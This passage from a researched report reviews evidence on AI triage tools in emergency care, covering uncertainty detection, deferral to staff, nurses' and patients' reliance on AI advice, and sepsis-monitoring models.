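| Patients with and without a heart attack separately | 10,000 with chest pain | 500 of 520 |
| Each combination of complaint and outcome | All 20,000 | 520 of 520 |

"No heart attack" is the correct answer for 97.4% of all patients, 99.8% of those with nausea and 95% of those with chest pain. The first two guarantees therefore hold even if the system gives everyone only that answer. The system can meet the guarantee in the third row without taking nausea into account, because deferring the patients with chest pain covers 96% of heart attacks. Only a guarantee specific to patients with both nausea and a heart attack protects them, and the system can meet it only by deferring everyone with nausea.

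The model isn't overconfident about the group as a whole, since 9,980 of the 10,000 are harmless cases, but it is confidently wrong about the other 20. Li and colleagues criticise detectors for a related fault, which they showed by training an image model on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then testing it on dogs. The Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537, barely better than chance, because the model's training hadn't required it to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat. A better detector could detect the dogs, but it could not flag the 20 heart attack patients without also flagging the other 9,980 people.

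Real records are rarely identical. Age, diabetes or an old heart attack may raise one patient's risk above another's, and a model that uses those details can give some of the 20 a higher score. Those higher scores come from better risk prediction, not from detecting unfamiliar cases.

### Detectors tested on hospital records

In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) tested 24 detectors on two databases of intensive care patients. They trained models to predict death in hospital, then measured how well each detector separated familiar patients from several kinds of unfamiliar ones. The table shows results for two of the detectors, applied to one type of neural network trained on the larger database. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector tends to rate unfamiliar records as more familiar than the familiar ones.

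| Unfamiliar records | AUC, Mahalanobis distance | AUC, highest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| Patients from the other database | 0.969 | 0.636 |
| Other ethnic groups, after training on White patients | 0.584 | 0.513 |
| People aged 70 or under, after training on older people | 0.516 | 0.471 |
| One value multiplied by 10 | 0.744 | 0.494 |
| One value multiplied by 1,000 | 0.913 | 0.168 |

The distance score detected records from another database and grossly corrupted values, but it could hardly detect an absent age group. No detector did much better. Across both databases and all methods, the AUC for age ranged from 0.44 to 0.57.

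The highest class probability became less useful as the corruption got worse. When one value was 1,000 times too large, this probability was higher for the corrupted record than for an intact one about 83% of the time. Two of the three types of network extend learned patterns far beyond the training data, so a more extreme value can produce a more extreme prediction. The third, a transformer, reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. A hospital can catch a heart rate of 800 more simply by checking whether each value is physically possible.

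An earlier study had similar results with ensembles. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, left whole groups of patients out of the training data and tested whether various uncertainty scores flagged them. The groups included newborns, women, men, Black patients, White patients, patients with planned admissions, and people with epilepsy, kidney failure or thyroid disease. The scores flagged only the newborns, whose measurements differed most from everyone else's.

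These tests may make the detectors look worse than they are for triage. If people of 68 and 72 have similar records, a detector can't separate them, but the model may work well for both anyway. It matters more whether detectors find the model's errors. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) tested this on recordings of brain activity and found that detectors predicted how well a model performed when errors came from both unfamiliar recordings and difficult familiar ones. By contrast, *CURE-OOD* (2026) found that standard detectors can fail when cancer patients' CT scans are taken with different scanner settings.

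The best case for such methods comes from Yuksekgonul, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Confidence*. They define how atypical a record is as

*a*(*x*) = −max<sub>y</sub> log P(*x* | *y*)

where *y* is the outcome. A record is atypical if it is rare among patients with every outcome. In tests on images and text, models were less accurate and more overconfident on such inputs. Adjusting the confidence for atypicality improved its calibration, and in a test on skin lesions it improved performance across skin tones without using any information about skin tone.

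This could help with very old patients or rare combinations of signs, for which there is little training data. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues use "atypical" to mean rare in the data, while doctors use it for a serious illness without its usual signs. In the heart attack example, 51% of the people without a heart attack have nausea and fatigue, so a heart attack patient with the same symptoms counts as typical by this formula.

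### Confidence in severe undertriage

Language models can report a probability for each urgency level, and a hospital might hope that the highest probability would drop before a dangerous error. The benchmark *ELICITED* (Zhu, Shi and Zhou, August 2026) tested this by turning the records of 4,041 emergency visits into conversations between two language models. One played the clinician and could see the patient's vital signs and earlier diagnoses. The other played the patient and could see details such as the complaint, pain score and medicines. A verification step checked the facts in the conversation against the record.

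Eleven models then read the finished conversations for 1,013 visits and assigned a probability to each of the five Emergency Severity Index levels. The most probable level counted as the model's rating, and its probability as the model's confidence. A rating counted as undertriage if it was less urgent than the level the nurse recorded.

Qwen3.5-9B undertriaged the lowest share of visits, 33.7%, and GLM-4.7-Flash the highest, 62.1%. GPT-5.6 undertriaged 37.3% and Claude Fable 5 undertriaged 41.3%, even though Claude Fable 5 agreed best with the recorded levels overall. These rates don't apply to an ordinary department, because Zhu and colleagues deliberately included many very ill patients. In the full set of visits, nurses had rated 48% of patients level I or II.

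Zhu and colleagues defined severe undertriage as assigning level IV or V to a patient whose recorded level was I or II. They compared each model's average confidence in those errors with its average confidence in correct ratings, leaving out models with fewer than ten severe errors. Most of the remaining models were about as confident in their severe errors as in their correct ratings, or more confident. Deferring their low-confidence ratings to a person would therefore do little to catch the most dangerous errors. MedGemma-1.5-4B made no severe errors because it never assigned level IV or V, but it still undertriaged 40.5% of visits.

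GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 were less confident on average when they were severely wrong. This is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that a confidence threshold would work for deferring cases to a person. If the scores for right and wrong ratings overlap widely, catching most of the severe errors means deferring many correct ratings too. The nurse's level was also the reference standard, so a model that confidently repeated a nurse's low rating of a heart attack with few obvious symptoms counted as correct.

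Allowing a model to abstain may not be enough either. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) removed important information from medical questions. A model that could decline to answer did so in only 13% of the cases where human reviewers thought it should.

### Which cases deferral catches

Deferral works best when something in the record is visibly wrong. A mistyped reading or a faulty device can produce values far outside the training data. A distance score should also flag newborns if the system was trained only on adults. A language model should assign a low probability to a note in a language absent from the training data, so a version of Yuksekgonul's measure could detect it, although none of these studies tested that in triage. Detection is less certain for the diver with an aching shoulder and tingling fingers, because only the mention of the dive sets the record apart.

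*CRS-Triage* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a deferral rule designed for emergency records. One part of the model predicts urgency from the vital signs and other structured data, and another predicts it from the text. The confidence score falls when readings are missing, when the text is short or unclear, and when the two predictions conflict. If the note reads "indigestion" but the patient has a heart rate of 130 and low blood pressure, the conflict can trigger deferral. This would catch some atypical cases. If the vital signs are also normal, both parts predict low urgency and there is no conflict to trigger deferral.

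The rule also treats undertriage as worse than overtriage. During training, the penalty for each possible rating is

penalty = λ × number of levels by which the rating is wrong

with a larger λ for undertriage. The model learns to give low confidence to cases where it expects a high penalty. But in the nausea group, that expected penalty is small because only 1 patient in 500 is having a heart attack. If a rule had to choose between treating the whole group as urgent and clearing it, treating it as urgent would cost less only if a missed heart attack counted more than 499 times as much as a false alarm.

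### What deferral costs

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a model that compares each patient's data with stored examples of septic and non-septic patients. If the data resemble neither well enough, it labels the case "indeterminate". Across more than 6 million predictions, it applied this label to roughly 20% of those for non-septic patients and 8% of those for septic patients. At a second hospital, it raised 78 to 86% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network.

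That benefit comes from withholding predictions for unfamiliar cases, not from sending those cases to a person. Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate result. The risk appears small for sepsis as a whole, since typically about 1% of septic patients had every relevant prediction withheld. They don't report separate results for sepsis without fever or an obvious infection.

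*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* reports that sepsis deaths fell by 17% in relative terms when two emergency departments introduced COMPOSER. That fall was associated with the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much deferral contributed. The newer system it describes sends patients with uncertain risk scores to a language model, which assesses sepsis alongside other possible diagnoses. This leaves fewer cases for staff, but the language model may underrate the same patients as the original model.

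More cautious systems can defer most of their cases. In *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026), the conformal sets came close to their 90% target, but 72.7% of them contained both outcomes. Suppose an emergency department sees 200 patients a day and each deferral takes a nurse five minutes. Deferring 20% would take 3 hours and 20 minutes of nursing time a day, and deferring 72.7% would take about 12 hours.

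Deferral may also delay care more for some groups of patients than for others. The method in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) limits the error rate in every group by deferring more cases from groups where the model makes more errors. If deferred patients have to wait for a reviewer, those groups will wait longest. A hospital can reduce this risk by giving every deferred patient a provisional urgency level that is high enough to be safe.

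Deferral also helps only if the person can get information the system didn't have. Reviewing all 10,000 people with nausea and fatigue for five minutes each would take 833 hours, or about 42 hours per heart attack. To identify the 20 people having heart attacks, a nurse would have to go beyond the intake note, for example by asking about jaw pain or ordering an ECG. Staff may also interpret a deferral as reassurance. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites an experiment in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than clinicians who had no model.

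## What nurses and patients do with the system's advice

A low rating from an intake system does harm only if the person who receives it accepts it. In an emergency department, that person is usually a nurse, who can assign a different level. At home, it is the patient or a relative, who has to decide whether to call an ambulance.

### A triage tool in three emergency departments

In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (NEJM AI, 2025), Taylor and colleagues tested what happens when nurses get advice from the model that predicts critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission. After the nurse enters the complaint and vital signs, the screen shows a recommended triage level from 1 to 5 with a short explanation. The nurse records whether they agree and then assigns a level, which may differ from the recommendation.

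Three departments in one health system in the northeastern US introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared the 180 days before its introduction with the 180 days after. The counts below come from *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a later analysis of the same visits, except for the first row, which is the totals minus the other two rows.

| Level assigned by the nurse | Before | After |
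|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| 4 or 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |

Nurses gave low ratings to a much larger share of patients after the change. Yet they recognised more of the patients who later died in hospital or went to intensive care, according to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a news article that quotes the paper at length. This could happen if the tool helped nurses rank patients better. Critically ill patients also reached intensive care more than two hours sooner.

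The mix of patients at each level also changed. Nurses placed more older patients in the urgent levels and more young ones in the low levels. Breathlessness became more common among patients rated urgent, and chest pain among those rated low. This looks like an improvement for older patients and for those having a heart attack without chest pain. But these figures don't measure how many urgent cases nurses missed in each group, and a 30-year-old with chest pain from a torn aorta might be worse off than before.

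The study had no comparison departments, and its two consecutive half-years covered different seasons. It did not follow patients after they left, so it could not detect emergencies that both the nurse and the doctor missed. This matters more than usual because the number of low ratings rose by more than 12,000. The same group examined fairness between patients in *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (Hinson, Levin and colleagues, 2025). Three of that paper's seven authors worked for Beckman Coulter Diagnostics, the tool's vendor.

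Nurses who agreed with the tool most generally did better than the tool alone, while those who agreed with it least did worse. A nurse who accepted every recommendation would do exactly as well as the tool, so if the comparison used the same patients, the first group's few disagreements must have improved the ratings on balance. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that these nurses may simply have been more skilled and known when to trust the tool.

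### Which low scores people correct

Nurses sometimes overrule the software, usually to raise the urgency. Physician's Weekly summarises a study of 229,744 emergency visits in which a program assigned a level on the Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale, which also runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Nurses changed 8.5% of the levels. Among the changed visits, patients whom nurses placed in levels 4 and 5 had fewer deaths, admissions and intensive care consultations than patients whom the program had placed there.

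Nurses therefore seem to have caught some seriously ill patients whom the program had underrated. A higher rating can lead to an admission or a consultation, but it is unlikely to explain the difference in deaths. But the comparison leaves out the other 91.5% of visits, so it can't show how many low scores nurses wrongly accepted.

Research on doctors may show which patients benefit from overrides. The HEART score estimates the danger to someone with chest pain by adding points for the patient's history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood. A history that sounds more like a heart attack earns more points. *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* (2026) looked at patients whom doctors admitted despite a low total. Doctors admitted 19 of the 21 low-scoring patients with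 the maximum troponin points. They were also more likely to admit low-scoring patients who had heart failure, kidney disease or more points for history.

So doctors overruled the score when something specific looked wrong, such as a suspicious history. A patient with a vague story and normal results gave them less reason to overrule it. Triage nurses may behave differently, but they decide before any blood results arrive and so have even less to go on. It is therefore doubtful that overrides will protect the patients who are hardest for the software to assess.

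Nurses' impressions may also add little to a good model on average. At six Mount Sinai emergency departments, nurses predicted at triage which of 46,912 patients would be admitted. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) reports that nurses identified 64.8% of those admitted, a model identified 70.8%, and combining the two predictions was no better than using the model alone. But these results are for admission, and an average over thousands of ordinary visits would hardly change if nurses recognised a few atypical emergencies that the model missed.

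### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated advice and to discount evidence against it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the system did not prompt them. Both can happen to an underrated patient when the nurse accepts the level IV rating and then nobody reassesses the patient because no alert prompts them to.

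In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) tested three kinds of AI support for recognising patients about to need emergency care. The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%, but inaccurate ones made it far worse, according to AONL's *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*.

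*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025) measured how AI feedback changed the accuracy of people interpreting X-rays. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8. Among students, correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.0 points and incorrect feedback lowered it by 9.6. Students also became 3.4 points less accurate on X-rays that showed disease, across correct and incorrect AI feedback combined.

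By these figures, the same advice can help most patients and harm a few. If triage staff reacted as the students did, advice would help a group of patients only if it was correct for more than about 42% of them. Suppose it is correct for 90% of typical patients and 30% of atypical ones. Staff would then make about 107 more correct decisions per 1,000 typical patients than without advice, and about 28 fewer per 1,000 atypical patients. A hospital with mostly typical patients would see its overall accuracy improve, and could miss the harm to atypical patients if it measured nothing else.

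Experience reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they believed came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Each gap includes the benefit of correct suggestions, so it overstates the harm of wrong ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which encouraged trust. A triage tool may build trust in the same way, because it will usually have been right about hundreds of ordinary patients before an atypical one arrives.

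Other studies have found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated whether more than 25% of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. They changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments (7%) and corrected a mistake in 29. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right or the pathologist was already wrong. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger, which is a worry for triage.

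Laboratory studies may overstate automation bias in practice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own work, and several of the studies that found a strong effect used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. Still, triage nurses have only a few minutes and often can't check the system's advice, so they have less chance to catch a mistake than experts doing many other tasks.

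### Making it easier to disagree

The pathologists had to give their own answers before they saw the AI's, and some still abandoned a correct one. Even if recording the nurse's first rating doesn't prevent this, it lets the hospital count how often nurses lower a correct high rating after seeing the system's advice.

Explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026). In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians saw biased answers from a language model about rare blood diseases. Their own answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help. In triage, a plausible explanation for a low rating, such as normal vital signs and no chest pain, may itself persuade a nurse to accept it.

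Withholding doubtful advice has a drawback too. The full title of *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) states that the method also increases false negatives.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work. Triage software can create this kind of work. *Effect of training on nurse agreement using an electronic triage system* (2007) describes a Canadian program, eTRIAGE, that let nurses override a score and give a reason, such as an impression of higher acuity. These reasons can help a hospital find complaints that its software underrates, but typing them takes time. A reasonable compromise is to let nurses raise the urgency with one click and give the reason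 later.

Nurses may also hesitate if they fear blame. Emergency nurses interviewed in China for *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (2026) had only a vague idea of their responsibilities when AI assists with triage. TechTarget reports that when a Massachusetts health system introduced KATE AI, its leaders worked with the nurses' union to assure staff that they had the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool.

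### Members of the public with a chatbot

A patient at home has no medical training to help them judge a chatbot's advice, and also decides what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well 1,298 adults in the UK could use chatbots for medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the best course of action for each from five options, ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

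The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses in total. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

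| Model | Correct course of action, model alone | Relevant condition named, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned while talking to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

Participants with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high in the control group. About 43% of responses gave the correct course of action, and the groups did not differ significantly on this measure. All four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

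Information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. Participants added symptoms later in just seven of those. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

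Small differences in wording could greatly change the model's advice. Two participants described the same bleed around the brain in very similar messages. One got advice to lie down in a dark room, and the other got advice to seek emergency care.

Accuracy fell much more for diagnosis than for urgency when people used the models. The models alone identified a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but people using them did so only around a third of the time. The models alone chose the correct course of action 56% of the time, compared with 43% for people using them, so much of the error in urgency was already present in the models' own answers. The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better alone. Any improvement for their users would depend on whether the chatbot asks about missing symptoms and gives one clear instruction instead of a list of possibilities.

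The scenarios involved common conditions, and Bean and colleagues note that results might differ for less typical ones. Atypical patients could well fare worse, because participants were given the symptoms to read, while a real patient with nausea and an aching jaw may not think the jaw is worth mentioning.

Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find difficult. This is a reason to be cautious about the many tests of triage conversations in which a model plays the patient.

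Patients' own pain ratings can also lower the urgency a system assigns them. *Agreement and Classification Performance of a Mobile Self-Triage Application* (2026) studied an app that asks some users to score their pain. Among the 411 patients who gave a score, the average was 2.4 for those the app undertriaged, 4.6 for those whose level matched the reference, and 6.9 for those it overtriaged. The app assigned many patients with clearer danger signs an urgency level before asking about pain, so the scores had more influence on the rest. This puts patients at a disadvantage if they play down their pain or have a serious illness that causes little of it.

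### Training, feedback and a doctor at triage

Refresher training is one remedy that doesn't depend on a particular symptom or on any software, but its effects can fade. This may have happened among Ontario's ambulance crews, whose improvement was on course to disappear in about seven years. That improvement followed a change in the rules as well as training, so training alone might achieve less.

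Nurses also rarely learn what happened to the patients they underrated. Jeremiah Hinson, an emergency physician at Johns Hopkins, argues in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy* that nurses should be told when a patient they rated level 4 soon went to intensive care, or when a patient who seemed fine went home and came back two days later with a serious diagnosis. Return visits are especially useful for learning about atypical illness, because the records of the first visit contain no sign of an error.

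Nurses get too little feedback on their own cases to learn about any one condition. Suppose a nurse triages 6,000 patients a year. At the rates in the seven departments that Yiadom and colleagues studied, about five of those patients would have a major heart attack, and roughly every year and a half one such patient would not get a timely ECG. A department with 100,000 visits a year would have about ten of these missed or late ECGs a year, enough for all its nurses to review together. The review should also include needless alarms, or nurses may respond by rating everyone as more urgent.

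A doctor at triage can order a scan or blood test that no nurse-led protocol covers. This could help patients whose complaint triggers no protocol, such as someone whose heart attack causes fainting or numb arms. But doctors can share the nurses' stereotypes, as Mullainathan and Obermeyer's findings on chest pain suggest. A doctor who sees the intake system's low rating first may be no more likely than the nurse to question it.

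## Monitors that watch for deterioration or crisis

A patient who gets a low rating at triage may wait for hours, which leaves time to correct the mistake. A monitor is software that watches a person or a conversation after intake and raises an alert. The protection it adds depends on whether it fails on the same patients as intake did:

share missed by both = share missed at intake × share of those patients whom the monitor also misses

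Suppose intake misses 20% of urgent patients and a monitor misses 40%. If their errors are independent, 8% of urgent patients get past both. But if the monitor misses 80% of the patients whom intake missed and 30% of the rest, its overall miss rate is still 40%, and 16% of urgent patients get past both.

*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* reports figures for this overlap. Its model ran at triage, and the test data included 3,821 visits by patients with sepsis. The model missed 2.5% of the cases in which staff began sepsis screening within 30 minutes, and 24% of the others. If the errors of staff and model had been unrelated, 8.2% of the septic patients would have been missed by both at that point. The actual figure was 13.5%. The model still flagged 1,635 septic patients whom staff had not yet started screening, so it could be useful if it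 doesn't raise too many false alarms.

### From repeated measurements to an alert

The simplest monitor is an early warning score. It assigns points to vital signs such as breathing rate, blood pressure and temperature, and the total guides what staff do next (*The Usability of Continuous Monitoring Devices With Deterioration Alerting Systems*, 2026).

Suppose a score gives two points for a heart rate above 110, two for more than 20 breaths a minute and one for a temperature above 38 °C, with an alert at five points. A 40-year-old with pneumonia has a heart rate of 115, a breathing rate of 24 and a temperature of 38.6 °C, which triggers the alert. An 80-year-old on a beta-blocker has the same infection and breathing rate, but a heart rate of 85 and a temperature of 36.9 °C, and so gets only two points. Measuring again won't trigger an alert unless heart rate and temperature both rise above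 their cut-offs.

Trained monitors also turn repeated inputs into a score and compare it with a threshold. The most widely studied is a sepsis model from Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the model's second version at nine hospitals in the northeastern US. Every 15 minutes, the model scored each patient from 0 to 100 using age, diagnoses, vital signs, laboratory results, drugs and other data.

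A model can produce new scores without new measurements. If a nurse takes a patient's blood pressure at 10:00 and not again until 13:00, the model produces about a dozen scores using the same reading. Missing data can also make a patient look healthier. In Dutta's set-up, a blank entry for oxygen treatment counted as breathing ordinary air. The model handled other gaps itself and could have learned to treat a missing blood test as a sign of health, which would lower the score of a septic patient whom nobody had thought to test. Dutta and colleagues did not examine whether this happened.

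### Fewer measurements for patients rated low

*Evaluation of Nurse‐Led Triage in the Emergency Department* (Selva‐Medrano, Laredo‐Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) analysed 493,211 visits to a Spanish hospital that uses a five-level scale, where level I is the most urgent. The table shows how often nurses recorded vital signs at triage and how often patients were reassessed.

| Triage level | Blood pressure recorded | Heart rate recorded | Assessed again |
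|---|---|---|---|
| II | 80.2% | 68.1% | 18.6% |
| III | 71.8% | 65.0% | 17.2% |
| IV | 33.8% | 31.2% | 10.3% |
| V | 12.4% | 10.5% | 13.9% |

Nurses had good reason not to measure everything in someone with a minor injury, and they may have taken some readings without recording them. A low rating leads to fewer measurements, but a nurse who doesn't measure a patient's blood pressure may also give a low rating because nothing looks abnormal. Whatever the reason, a monitor that relies on the record has little information about most patients in levels IV and V.

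After triage, patients rated less urgent generally have their vital signs recorded less often. *Development and Comparative Performance of Physiologic Monitoring Strategies in the Emergency Department* (Kim and Jin, 2022) compared nurses' records with continuous readings from bedside monitors during 25,751 visits to Stanford's emergency department. The typical gap between recorded sets of vital signs was 13 minutes for patients rated level I, the most urgent, on the Emergency Severity Index, 45 minutes for level II, 71 for level III and 65 for level IV.

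The bedside monitors detected new low blood pressure in 1,417 patients, and nurses recorded it in 25.7% of them. Nurses recorded new low oxygen in 13.3% of the patients who had it, with a typical delay of 67 minutes. Many of the unrecorded changes may have been brief or harmless, because the study counted one-minute averages and set the oxygen cut-off at 95%. But software that reads only the nurses' entries would also miss the serious ones. The problem is probably worse in waiting rooms, since everyone in this study had a monitored bed and only 317 were rated level IV.

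### The original Epic model before and after treatment

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, an independent evaluation at the University of Michigan reported an AUC of only 0.63. At the hospital's alert threshold, the model identified 33% of septic patients, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, according to the summary by Dutta and colleagues.

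In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) then examined how much of the model's apparent accuracy came from scores calculated after staff suspected sepsis. They studied 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis, and counted an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign of suspicion. In 85% of the septic stays, such an order came before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

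| Scores included | AUC | Septic patients flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

When only the earliest scores counted, the model ranked patients no better than chance. One likely reason is that it used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's decision to treat sepsis could itself raise the score. This is especially unhelpful for atypical patients, because doctors who don't suspect sepsis don't order antibiotics, and the score then lacks the input that raises it for recognised patients.

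Much of the drop probably came from having less information early in the stay, rather than from copying doctors. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, without any current orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 over the same two periods, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The test may also have slightly understated accuracy, because it used each patient's highest score. A patient who never developed sepsis could have several days to reach a high score, while a septic patient might have only a few hours before the first order.

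### The updated model in 2025 and 2026

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals adapt to their own past records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 health care organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and compares the two versions on 227,091 visits and hospital stays in four US health systems.

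The new version did better everywhere, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. In a test similar to Kamran's, which counted only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order, its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. For the septic patients it caught, the typical warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before staff acted, depending on the health system.

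These results still leave many missed cases. Wong and colleagues set each system's threshold so that the model identified 60% of septic patients. At that setting, 13 to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The 60% excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers the model's scores unreliable for them. These patients made up 9.8 to 30.1% of all septic patients, and if they count as missed, the model identified between 42 and 54% of all septic patients. Staff may have recognised many of them quickly without the model, since they were so ill so early.

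The AUCs also depend on crediting the model for a patient if it gave one high score at any time before sepsis began. Only 25 to 44% of the individual scores calculated in the four hours before sepsis were above the threshold, so one low score shouldn't reassure a nurse.

Dutta and colleagues ran the updated model silently on 198,494 visits and hospital stays, so its scores couldn't influence care. The model's AUC was 0.89 under the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires signs of both infection and organ failure. The AUC did not fall when they excluded scores generated after the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures, but it fell to 0.75 when they excluded scores generated after the first lactate order. They overlook this drop in their discussion, where they report no significant loss before clinicians recognised sepsis. The drop may partly reflect a different mix of patients, because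 another measure of accuracy, which depends on how common sepsis is, rose as the AUC fell.

The study also reports results by triage level:

| Emergency Severity Index level | Patients with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| I | 227 of 1,245 (18.2%) | 0.74 |
| II | 2,674 of 53,647 (5.0%) | 0.86 |
| III | 1,738 of 96,182 (1.8%) | 0.88 |
| IV | 30 of 25,534 (0.1%) | 0.95 |

The model appears to work best for level IV patients, whom nurses rated least urgent, because most of them have minor problems and a septic patient is easy to rank above someone with a sprained ankle. The study doesn't report how many of the 30 septic patients in level IV would have triggered an alert at a given threshold. That count also excludes anyone sent home with unrecognised sepsis.

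Of the septic patients in the table, 38% had been rated III or IV at triage. Some probably became septic only later, so not all of these ratings were errors, but the figure shows how many cases a good monitor could catch.

Neither evaluation gives separate results for patients without fever or with weakened immunity. Wong and colleagues checked for differences by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that performance was closely tied to how common sepsis was in each group, with no major differences beyond that. This doesn't establish that the model works equally well at every age, because sepsis was more common in older patients. Results by age are also a poor substitute for results by fever or immune status, since many older people with sepsis do have a fever.

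The definition used to train these models may make their alerts late. For *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinicians' treatment times*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In Dutta's study, the model's typical warning came 3.4 hours before that point, at a threshold that caught 82% of cases. By the clinicians' standard, many of those warnings would have been too late. However, reading a prepared case is easier than noticing the same signs on a busy shift, and eight cases can't represent all sepsis.

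### Checking patients again while they wait

Scheduled reassessment gives both nurses and software new information. *Triage systems in low-resource emergency care settings* cites a systematic review in which triage identified only 36 to 74% of severe sepsis. The paper also argues for reassessing patients first rated non-urgent, because patients who arrive early in an illness may not yet meet the criteria for a higher level. *Repeated vital sign measurements in the emergency department predict patient deterioration* supports reassessing patients with suspected infection. More than a quarter of them deteriorated within 72 hours, and repeated measurements, especially of blood pressure, helped predict which ones.

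Older people may benefit most from monitoring. In *Factors related to changes in severity among adult and older adult patients* (Narongsanoi, Banharak and colleagues, 2024), nurses at a Thai hospital rated 421 patients twice on the Emergency Severity Index, typically about an hour apart. Among patients aged 60 or over, 44.3% moved to a more urgent level and 12.9% to a less urgent one, compared with 11.4% and 9.6% of younger adults.

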